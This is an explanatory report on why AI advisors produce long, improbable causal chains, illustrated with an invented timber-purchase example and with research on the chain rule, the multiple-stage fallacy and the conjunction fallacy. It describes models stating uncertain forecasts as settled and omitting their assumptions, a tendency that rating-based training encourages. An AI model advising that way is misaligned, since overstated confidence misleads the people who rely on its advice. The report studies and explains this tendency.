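# Improbable long causal chains in advice from AI systems

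## What a causal chain in AI advice is

A causal chain is a series of events in which each event supposedly causes the next. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce causal chains when people ask them for advice. Each step can sound likely while the chain as a whole is very unlikely, because the chain comes true only if every step does. A reader who judges the steps one at a time can therefore trust the chain's ending far too much.

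In this report, an AI advisor is a language model that someone asks what will happen, why something happened or what to do. It may work alone or as an agent, which can use tools such as web search before it answers. Many chatbot users ask for this kind of advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, 45% of 121 participants reported asking a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% reported never doing so. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories. Among subjective personal questions, requests for the model's judgement or decision became more common over time, and the donors underestimated how often they made them. Both groups were small and the first consisted mostly of regular chatbot users, so the findings are weak evidence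 about the general public.

### The timber example

A European joinery firm, which makes windows and staircases, asks an AI advisor whether to buy two years' supply of timber now. The firm, the question and the answer are all invented, and they will serve as the running example. The advisor answers that:

1. western Canada will have severe fires;
2. the authorities there will cut logging quotas;
3. American builders will turn to Nordic timber;
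4. Nordic mills will run short;
5. European timber prices will rise 40%.

The advisor concludes that the firm should buy now. Nothing in this answer is absurd. It names places and a trade route, it includes a figure, and each step gives a reason for the next. But it gives no probability for any step or for the whole chain.

Readers of such an answer can easily confuse three probabilities. A link probability is the probability of one event in the chain, given that all the earlier events have happened. For step 2, it is the probability that the authorities cut quotas after a severe fire season. The probability that they cut quotas in an ordinary year may be much lower. The chain probability is the probability that all five events happen.

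The endpoint probability is the probability that the last event happens by any route. European prices could rise 40% because a storm flattens Swedish forests or a strike closes the Baltic ports, with no fire in Canada. The endpoint probability is therefore at least as high as the chain probability, and may be much higher. Alternative routes are common in real subjects. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) points out that a cause may lead to the same effect through either heavy rainfall or drought.

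The chain probability covers only whether the events happen. The advisor makes the stronger claim that each event also causes the next. Canadian authorities might cut quotas after a bad fire season for a reason unrelated to the fires, such as protecting wildlife. All five events could then happen, and the advisor's story would still be partly wrong.

### Why models write such chains easily

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgement, describes the standard process, in which the model generates tokens from left to right and draws each one from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Training is based on these conditional distributions and does not include causal analysis of the question. Once the model has written about the fires, a sentence about logging quotas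 fits well, and after that, so does a sentence about American builders looking elsewhere. By step 4, the model continues the text as though the fires were an established fact.

In prose, a link with a high probability reads roughly like a step that fits the one before it. A model can generate a series of such steps without tracking how improbable the whole story has become. It can write out a running estimate if its prompt or training calls for one, and current models often generate long stretches of reasoning before they answer. Models tend to omit this estimate by default, but developers and users can work against that.

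Models can also write causal chains on request. *Com²* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning, prompted a model to start from a given event and write two chains of five events each. The first chain had to be common in real life and the second much less probable, but both had to be reasonable. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) gives a model the initial cause and the final effect and asks it to fill in every possible chain between them. Both prompts asked for chains, so a smooth chain is little evidence that its ending is likely.

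The same holds for arguments in general. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each of 200 answers to commonsense questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For the answer "bedroom", the model wrote one argument that a bedroom is private and another that people in many households share theirs. Arguments for wrong answers raised people's average plausibility ratings of those answers by just under half a point on a five-point scale. An advisor could just as easily have told the joinery firm that high interest rates will slow American housebuilding, leaving Nordic mills with unsold stock and pushing prices down.

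A model's token probabilities measure how likely it is to generate a sentence, not how likely the event in the sentence is to happen, so they are not a reliable way to spot a weak story. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes this distinction and gives several reasons why the two probabilities differ. People write about things selectively. For example, they tend to mention a banana's colour when it is green and leave it out when it is yellow, which may be why models have been biased towards describing bananas as green. One event can also be worded in many ways, and the model's probability is split among them. Finally, a model that has learned to give the single best answer should concentrate on the most likely outcome. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best guess for every toss is heads, so the model should give the word "heads" a probability close to 1, even though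 the probability of the event is 0.6.

Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants an event's probability should have the model state it explicitly. They accept that stated probabilities are often inaccurate too, but regard this as a shortcoming that better models and training can reduce. In the timber story, then, a fluent, high-probability sentence about a 40% price rise is no evidence that the chain's endpoint is probable.

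### What training on ratings adds

After a model has learned to imitate text, developers usually train it further using scores for its answers. Many of these scores come from a reward model, a second program that has learned from human ratings which answers people prefer. If raters like detail and a confident tone, this training can push the model towards both.

The evidence that people prefer detailed answers is fairly strong, while the evidence for reward models is less uniform. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, a one standard deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, the strongest association of any feature they measured. Raters also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.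 Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from data used to train reward models. When only one of two answers had list-style formatting, as a numbered five-step chain does, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen and rejected answers in the preference data it examined were almost the same length, averaging 956 and 940 characters. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that an older one favoured wordy answers while several newer ones penalised them. The newer models' developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

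Confidence is a more consistent problem. Fein and colleagues added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers to test questions. All five reward models preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers with the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) studied confidence as measured by a model's internal probabilities rather than its tone. They trained one small open model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same tasks. Training it to imitate example answers cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034. Two methods that train on rewards or preferences made its confidence less reliable. These experiments used short questions with known answers, so they show a general pressure towards unhedged answers but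 do not measure how much that pressure affects long causal stories.

The tone of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedges were more common in wrong answers but did not reliably separate them from right ones. The study also included questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Of the 471 answers models attempted to these questions, only 27 stated an assumption or noted what was missing. The joinery firm's question likewise omits the kind of timber, the cost of storage and the cash the firm can spare, and an advisor may make assumptions about these without saying so.

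### Three uses of a chain

An AI can use the same five steps to predict a price rise, explain one that has already happened, or recommend a purchase. An answer may do more than one of these, as the timber answer does, but each needs to be judged by a different standard.

For a prediction, the firm needs the probability of the endpoint. It doesn't matter to a buyer whether fires or port strikes raise the price. The chain is useful here mainly as a list of things to check, and some AI forecasters present it that way. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, a specific figure that a reader can dispute. It then listed obstacles, all of which a successful project would have to overcome, including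 the biology of more than 200 viruses and people's reluctance to use nasal sprays regularly.

An explanation starts from a known ending. Suppose prices have risen 40% and the firm asks why. The probability of that ending no longer matters, and the question is which of several possible routes led to it. Choosing the fire story over other explanations requires evidence, such as whether quotas fell before American orders rose. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that when a model explains a human decision, a plausible rationale shows that the model can generate rationales, but not that it has found the real reason. People have the same weakness, and the paper cites research in which they gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

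Recommending an action requires comparing it with the alternatives. The firm has to weigh what it would gain by buying early if prices rise against what it would lose in storage costs and tied-up cash if they do not. If storage is cheap and a shortage would close the workshop, even an unlikely price rise may justify the purchase, but if the firm would have to borrow heavily, even a likely one may not. The timber answer goes from "prices will rise" to "buy now" without making this comparison.

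Models give this kind of directive advice in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 13,172 real conversations it had classed as having a moderate or severe potential to distort users' actions. These conversations included highly prescriptive guidance on business planning and financial decisions, and users very often sought directives or accepted them passively. Because the study selected the conversations for their risk, the count doesn't show how common they are among all conversations.

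A causal chain that accompanies a recommendation also serves as a justification, and justifications can persuade people without informing them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66.0% when they saw an argument that the answer was correct. When they saw arguments on both sides, they again accepted 57.3%, but were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, in one experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor their reported reliance on the AI.

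### Two sources of failure

Suppose the firm buys, and two years later prices have barely moved. The advisor may have reasoned badly, for example by treating "likely after a severe fire season" as "likely", or by overlooking something that pushes prices down, such as a rush to log the burned trees before they rot. Better reasoning from the same information would have avoided these mistakes.

The reasoning may also have been sound even though the predicted outcome didn't happen. The summer in Canada may have been wet by chance. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the part of forecasting error that comes from chance in the events themselves "irreducible error". They argue that trained people are already close to this limit when they forecast geopolitical events, so AI will not do meaningfully better. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room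 At The Top?* says that AI forecasters have come close to the best humans, but leaves open whether their accuracy will level off near that point or keep rising. Wherever the limit lies, some well-reasoned forecasts will be followed by the less likely outcome.

A single result is not enough to tell the two failures apart. If the advisor had put the chance of a 40% rise at one in ten, flat prices would be the expected result and no sign of a mistake. But bad luck is a weak defence for the timber answer, because the advisor gave no probability and presented an uncertain rise as settled. The firm could also profit from advice whose reasoning was wrong, for example if a port strike pushed prices up 40%.

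## How probability shrinks along a chain, and when it does not

The advisor in the timber example gave no probabilities. Once the firm supplies some, it can calculate the probability of the whole story and the probability of the price rise, which are quite different. People can also misuse the arithmetic by splitting a sound forecast into so many steps that it looks almost impossible.

### The chain rule

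The chain rule gives the probability that several events all happen. For three events it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A happens. In a causal chain, the factors on the right are the link probabilities. The rule is exact no matter how the events affect one another.

Suppose the firm gives the five steps these link probabilities, which are as invented as the story.

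| Event | Link probability | Probability that the story has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe fires in western Canada | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2. Lower logging quotas | 0.4 | 20% |
| 3. American builders turn to Nordic timber | 0.5 | 10% |
| 4. Nordic mills run short | 0.4 | 4% |
| 5. European prices rise 40% | 0.3 | 1.2% |

The chain probability is 1.2%, or about 1 in 83, although the least likely step has a probability of 0.3. Each uncertain step removes a share of the cases in which all the earlier steps happened.

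A long chain can still be probable if its links are nearly certain. Five links of 0.98 give a chain probability of 0.90. A quick lower bound for such cases is 1 minus the sum of the links' failure probabilities, here 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.90. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies this bound to the stages of a model's reasoning. For a chain of five equal links to be more likely than not, each link needs a probability of about 0.87, and in a chain of ten, about 0.93. Few steps in a story about fires, regulators and trade are that likely.

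### The endpoint has other routes

To work out the endpoint probability, the firm needs one more figure, the probability of a 40% rise if the first four events do not all happen. Suppose this is 0.05, to allow for all the other routes. The calculation is then:

0.04 × 0.3 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.012 + 0.048 = 0.060

That is 6.0%, five times the chain probability, and four-fifths of it comes from cases where the fire story fails somewhere. The figure for other routes, which the advisor left out, therefore matters more to the forecast than any link in the story. Doubling that figure to 0.10 would raise the endpoint probability to 10.8%.

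The same figures can be used to update the forecast as news arrives. A severe fire season raises the endpoint probability only from 6% to 7%, because three doubtful steps lie between the fires and a shortage at the mills. Quota cuts then raise it to 10%, American orders to 15%, and the shortage to 30%. Most of the useful evidence comes after the fires, though a manager who reads about them may feel that the advisor was right and buy at once.

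### The same chain as an explanation

Now suppose that prices have already risen 40% and the firm asks why. The chain accounts for 0.012 of the 0.060 probability of that rise, so the probability that all five events happened is 0.012/0.060, or 20%. The chain was a very poor prediction, but it is now a reasonable candidate explanation, because the price rise has ruled out all the cases in which prices stayed lower, and in nearly all of those at least one of the five events did not happen.

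Even 20% is too high for the advisor's claim, because the advisor also asserted that each event caused the next. A storm or a strike could push prices up in a year when the Nordic mills happen to be short. If other causes would have produced the rise in 5% of such years anyway, they account for 0.002 of the 0.012. The probability that the shortage made the difference is then about 17%.

People confused prediction with explanation in the case of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman tried for murdering her two infants. A medical expert testified that the chance of two cases of sudden infant death syndrome in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. Some press reports presented this as the probability that the deaths were accidental. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called that a serious error of logic. Two murders are also very unlikely, so the jury had to compare the two explanations rather than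 consider the improbability of only one. The jury convicted Clark, and the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in 2003.

### How errors in the links build up

Nobody can judge a link probability exactly, and small errors compound when they are all in the same direction. Five links of 0.6 give a chain probability of 0.078. Someone who estimates each link at 0.7 gets 0.168, more than twice as much, and over ten links the same error would multiply the result by 4.7. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but an advisor that slightly overrates every plausible step makes all its errors in the same direction.

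In the timber case, the endpoint probability changes much less than the chain probability. Raising the probability of each of the five links by a sixth, as in the move from 0.6 to 0.7, takes the chain probability from 1.2% to 2.6% but the endpoint probability only from 6.0% to 7.2%. If the firm has an hour to check figures, it should probably start with how often timber prices have jumped in the past, before refining its estimate of Canadian quota policy.

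### Why unconditional probabilities mislead

A common mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities, which measure how likely each event is in general. This gives the right answer when the events are independent, meaning that whether some occur does not change the probability of the others. In the timber story, a 40% price rise has a probability of 0.3 after the first four events but 0.06 overall. Using 0.06 for the last link would give a chain probability of 0.24%, a fifth of the correct figure. The same mistake can also make a chain look too likely. High American interest rates and a rush of American orders for Nordic timber may each be fairly likely, but high rates slow housebuilding, so the probability of both is lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

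The unconditional probabilities of the steps in a chain only loosely constrain the probability that all of them happen. Suppose five events each have a probability of 0.8. If they always happen together, the probability of all five is also 0.8. If they are independent, it is 0.33. It can even be 0 if each event fails in a different 20% of cases, because then one of them always fails. An advisor that calls each of five steps "80% likely" has therefore told the firm very little about the whole chain, unless it means 80% given that the earlier steps have happened.

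Olivier, in *Math BayesTheorem*, works through a financial example from statistician Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*. Five securities each have a 5% chance of default. The probability that all five default is 0.00003% if the defaults are independent and 5% if they are perfectly correlated, which is 160,000 times as high.

The figure of 1 in 73 million in the Clark trial had the same flaw. The expert had squared the estimated probability of one death in such a family. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) explained that this was invalid because unknown genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to such deaths and make a second one much more likely. *What are the odds?* (2025) similarly argues that, in a model of AI risk with several layers of protection, the relations between the layers make a catastrophe more probable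 than it might first appear.

In all three cases, treating the events as independent makes the combined event look rarer than it is. This typically happens when the events share a cause, and it is one reason to distrust very small probabilities calculated by multiplication.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, he reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and 0.5 multiplied by itself six times over is about 1.6%. Silver and his team also based the forecast on a comparison of Trump with earlier weak candidates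 such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann (Morris, 2016).

Trump won the nomination. Before he did, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, had used the forecast as an example of what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. In this fallacy, someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, multiplies their estimated probabilities and gets a number that is far too small. Yudkowsky pointed out that once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied a 74% chance.

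Yudkowsky's main explanation was that Silver had not estimated each stage's probability on the assumption that Trump had survived the earlier ones. A forecaster at stage five has to imagine a world in which Trump has already won four times, and in that world the forecaster's original view of Trump was probably wrong. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the weak candidate of August 2015 trying to collect delegates. Even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages find it hard, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

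He also argued that people avoid extreme probabilities. To match the market, a forecaster would have needed to give Trump about 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, which would have sounded overconfident in advance. A fictional dialogue about AI risk, *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, shows how far this reluctance can distort a result. Someone splits a claim with a correct probability of 0.9 into 24 parts. A listener who gives each part a seemingly generous 0.95 gets 0.29 for the whole claim. To recover 0.9, the parts would need to average about 0.996. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding stages.

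Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that a list of stages can omit other routes to the outcome, which may not require every stage. He thought this mattered little in Silver's case, though the Arbital entry adds that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that he did not need a fight at the convention.

The Trump forecast is weaker evidence for this diagnosis than it looks. One nomination cannot show that 2% was wrong, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting figure might have been reasonable. The market's 74% is a better test, but traders in March knew how much Trump had won by and which rivals were left, as well as that he had passed four stages. Correcting the last two stages alone would also raise the forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%.

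There is another explanation for the miss. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) wrote that the data had long pointed towards Trump, and agreed with Silver's admission that he had not built a real statistical model. Wang also discussed Silver's later view that the starting probability should have been 10–12%, which six stages of about 0.69 each would have produced. Raising each stage's probability from 0.5 to 0.69 is a modest change for a rough judgement, but over six stages it multiplies the result by about seven.

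### Kaufman's defence of staged estimates

Yudkowsky's harshest words were for a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance of success for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had avoided most of the errors on the list. His figures were conditional on the earlier stages going well. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He saw only one main route to revival and put the chief alternative, reviving the body itself, below 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had fixed a threshold in advance and would have signed up if his estimate had passed it.

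Kaufman conceded two points. In his first version, the various categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would imply. A commenter below Yudkowsky's text gave an example. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and this would make the later stages more likely. Someone estimating about 30 probabilities one by one can easily miss such a connection.

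He argued more broadly that breaking a large, uncertain question into steps helps people notice obstacles they would miss if they guessed the answer directly. He gave the example of conversion funnels, in which a company estimates the share of people who will move from each step to the next on the way to, say, a purchase. He reported that multiplying these rates works much better than guessing the final figure.

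Funnels have an advantage over most forecasts because the company can measure each rate among people who completed the previous step. The rates are therefore conditional and rest on many cases. The joinery firm doesn't have a large record of Nordic shortages following Canadian quota cuts, so its link probabilities are judgements, like Silver's.

### Which objections hold

The dispute gives no reason to doubt the chain rule itself. A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the rule is false, but accepted that people misuse the rule by treating optional stages as required or by conditioning badly. Kaufman and Yudkowsky both require conditional probabilities, but they disagree about whether people can estimate them well enough for the method to be worth using.

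The objection about conditioning is the most serious, because a forecaster can wrongly believe they have met it. In a recent argument over AI risk, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog split a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, into five stages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, which multiply to 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had explicitly conditioned on the earlier stages. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so does not guarantee that he had done it. Harms also objected to taking an "outside view" of each stage, which means using a general figure based on uncertainty about such questions. A late stage concerns a particular world in which several things have already gone wrong, and a general figure ignores what those failures would reveal.

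The objection about omitted routes applies to the endpoint probability, not the chain probability, and it matters more in some cases than in others. In the timber example, other routes supply 80% of the endpoint probability, so 1.2% would be far too low an estimate of the chance of a price rise. Kaufman thought that the other routes to revival added almost nothing. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lies between these cases. It estimates the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six conditional premises. Carlsmith called this a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit all the premises.

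The effect of the reluctance to give extreme figures depends on what the stages are. Splitting an event into finer stages cannot change its probability. The firm could divide "American builders turn to Nordic timber", which has a probability of 0.5, into asking for quotes and placing orders. If the two parts are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 0.71 to keep the total at 0.5. Someone who gives 0.5 to both gets 0.25, so the added detail makes the event look half as likely as it is. But if the advisor also predicts that Sweden will restrict timber exports, that is a new event, and it makes the whole story less probable unless it is certain.

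Most of the steps in the timber answer are separate events that are necessary to the story, so the chain's low probability is not a result of how the answer is presented. Silver's stages are harder to classify. Some were real hurdles, but the strengths that got a candidate through one would also help with the next, and a forecaster could have drawn the boundaries between stages in many other places.

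Carlsmith tried to check for this effect by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he was used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep his figures consistent. He also warned that a shorter list can hide conditions that need to hold. When he tried low and high figures for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to above 10%.

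There is little experimental evidence on whether staged estimates beat direct ones. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 research review that found few studies comparing the two approaches. Splitting the task improved accuracy in some of them, but these mostly concerned series such as sales figures, where forecasters estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. According to the review, splitting can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if people tire from making so many judgements.

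*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) is a closer test. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either with a direct probability or with several probabilities conditional on a related event. The researchers then combined the conditional probabilities. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. They were also less likely to be too extreme, the opposite of what Yudkowsky feared. But the method seems closer to the endpoint calculation above, which covers both the cases where the story holds and those where it fails, than to multiplying many stages together. The study therefore supports asking for conditional probabilities, but is weaker evidence about multiplying six factors of 0.5.

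Staged estimates also have a little support from practice. A participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting research programme, recalled that its top forecasters used them all the time, according to a comment passed on by readers of Yudkowsky's text. This is one person's recollection, but it fits badly with Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. It is more defensible to make both a staged and a direct estimate and investigate any large gap. If the firm's direct estimate of the probability of a 40% price rise is 15% and its staged estimate is 6%, either the 5% for other routes is too low or the fire story has influenced the direct estimate too much.

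### The opposite error with lists of alternatives

People can also inflate a probability by listing many ways for an event to happen. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 minus the product of their failure probabilities. Suppose the advisor lists ten possible causes of a timber price jump, including a storm, a port strike, a beetle outbreak and a new tariff. If the firm gives each a 5% chance, the probability of at least one is 40%. At 0.5% each, it is 4.9%. Few people can judge whether the chance of a beetle outbreak that causes a price jump is 5% or 0.5%, so the estimate can end up depending mainly on the length of the list.

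Harms gives an example of small risks accumulating over time. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligent AI in every year of the next century, and someone gives each year a 99% chance of survival because that seems reasonable. This implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century. But they haven't considered whether 99% suits a year like 2093, which would follow a long run of safe years. Surviving that long would be evidence that the world had become safer, just as four wins were evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than he had seemed.

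The joinery firm can check the total probability against past prices. If European timber prices have jumped 40% in about 5% of two-year periods, the probability of such a jump from all causes combined should also be roughly 5%, however many causes the advisor can name, unless something has changed.

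## Experiments on how people judge stories with many steps

The joinery firm can calculate that its advisor's story has a 1.2% chance of coming true, but most readers judge a story by feel. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that an extra detail can make a story feel more probable, although it can never raise the probability. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Most experiments use two events rather than five, and only some connect the events causally, so they are indirect evidence about long chains.

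### The Linda problem and its causal relatives

The best-known demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked the students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

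Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group. A feminist bank teller fits her description better than a bank teller does. When other students ranked eight statements about Linda, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

Expertise did little to prevent the error. In the eight-statement version, 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science made it. Practising doctors had an average error rate of 91% over five medical problems. In one, most of them thought that a woman with a blood clot in her lung was more likely to have both shortness of breath and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis. Statistical training helped when the question made the comparison obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two Linda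 statements directly, 36% made the error.

Some of Tversky and Kahneman's less famous problems are closer to the timber story than Linda's story is. Hers is not a causal chain, since being a feminist doesn't lead anyone to work in a bank. In one of the other problems, 115 students judged whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second answer. When the researchers made the man over 55 a different, unrelated person, the error rate fell to 29%, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused much of the error.

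In another problem, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above his being a drug addict. In a second group, which was told the killing might have been to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The second version is less probable because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an action seem more likely when the motive explains the action well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader straight away. The Canadian fires in the timber story meet all three conditions for a reader who hasn't been thinking about Canada.

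### Forecasts with a cause attached

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, both in 1983. The forecasters also answered a question about oil. In April, 245 students had answered similar questions, including one about a flood.

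| Outcome | Added cause | Mean estimate, outcome alone | Mean estimate, cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

These are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high estimates than ordinary averages. The more detailed story got the higher figure in every row, and for Poland its figure was more than three times as high.

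Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a story with a cause makes people think of a conditional probability, the chance of the effect given the cause. A suspension of relations would have been quite likely after an invasion, and this may have raised people's estimates of the chance that both would happen. People do not simply give the conditional probability, though. In another version of the heart attack problem, students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. A reader of the timber story could similarly overestimate the chance of both a shortage and a price rise because shortages push up prices.

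Each forecaster saw only one version of the Poland question, so, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have compared the two and taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". But using separate groups also allows a different defence of the forecasters. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007) argued that the invasion may have been a plausible route to a suspension that the first group had not thought of. The second group, whose question mentioned the invasion, could then reasonably have given a higher figure.

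This defence supports the second group's figure but implies that the first group's was too low. The two averages cannot both be right, and the experiment does not show which was further off. The same problem arises when an AI advisor tells the firm a story it had not considered. Suppose the firm had put the chance of a 40% price rise at 1% and now thinks the fire story has a 3% chance. It has to raise the first figure to at least 3% or lower the second. Raising the first may be correct, because the advisor may have pointed out a real risk.

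Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who forecast by imagining scenarios tend to favour an outcome that a series of likely steps would produce over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. According to *Regulatory Focus and the probability estimates*, research going back to 1973 has found that people generally overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. These tendencies would lead the joinery firm to overrate the 1.2% chance of the fire story and underrate the 4.8% chance that prices jump for some other reason.

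All these problems were designed to produce errors, as Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged, so the error rates do not show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life.

### The dispute over the word "probable"

Some psychologists doubted that the people in these experiments were reasoning badly. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that participants had understood the question differently from how the experimenters meant it. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, Linda's description is irrelevant, because she is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller, whatever she is like. A cooperative listener may therefore decide that "probable" must mean something like "plausible", and in that sense "feminist bank teller" is a reasonable answer.

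To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the usual error. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability", as used in the problem, to someone who did not speak German well. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common explanation was "possibility". Of the 15 students who had made the error, 12 gave no mathematical explanation.

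In a second study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group. This gave her description a purpose and made it odd to read the later probability question as another question about typicality. The share who made the error in their probability ranking fell from 88% to 59%, and among students who thought aloud, from 82% to 27%. These groups of students had only 22 to 24 members each, and the researchers could not explain why thinking aloud made such a difference.

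Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. None made the error of giving a higher number for feminist bank tellers. The question replaced the ambiguous word "probability", but it also asked for numbers instead of a ranking. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimated from other studies that asking for numbers accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

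Tversky and Kahneman had already seen a similar drop and explained it differently. When they asked for percentages in the heart attack survey, 65% of students made the error. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% of students made it, and the rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. They thought counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

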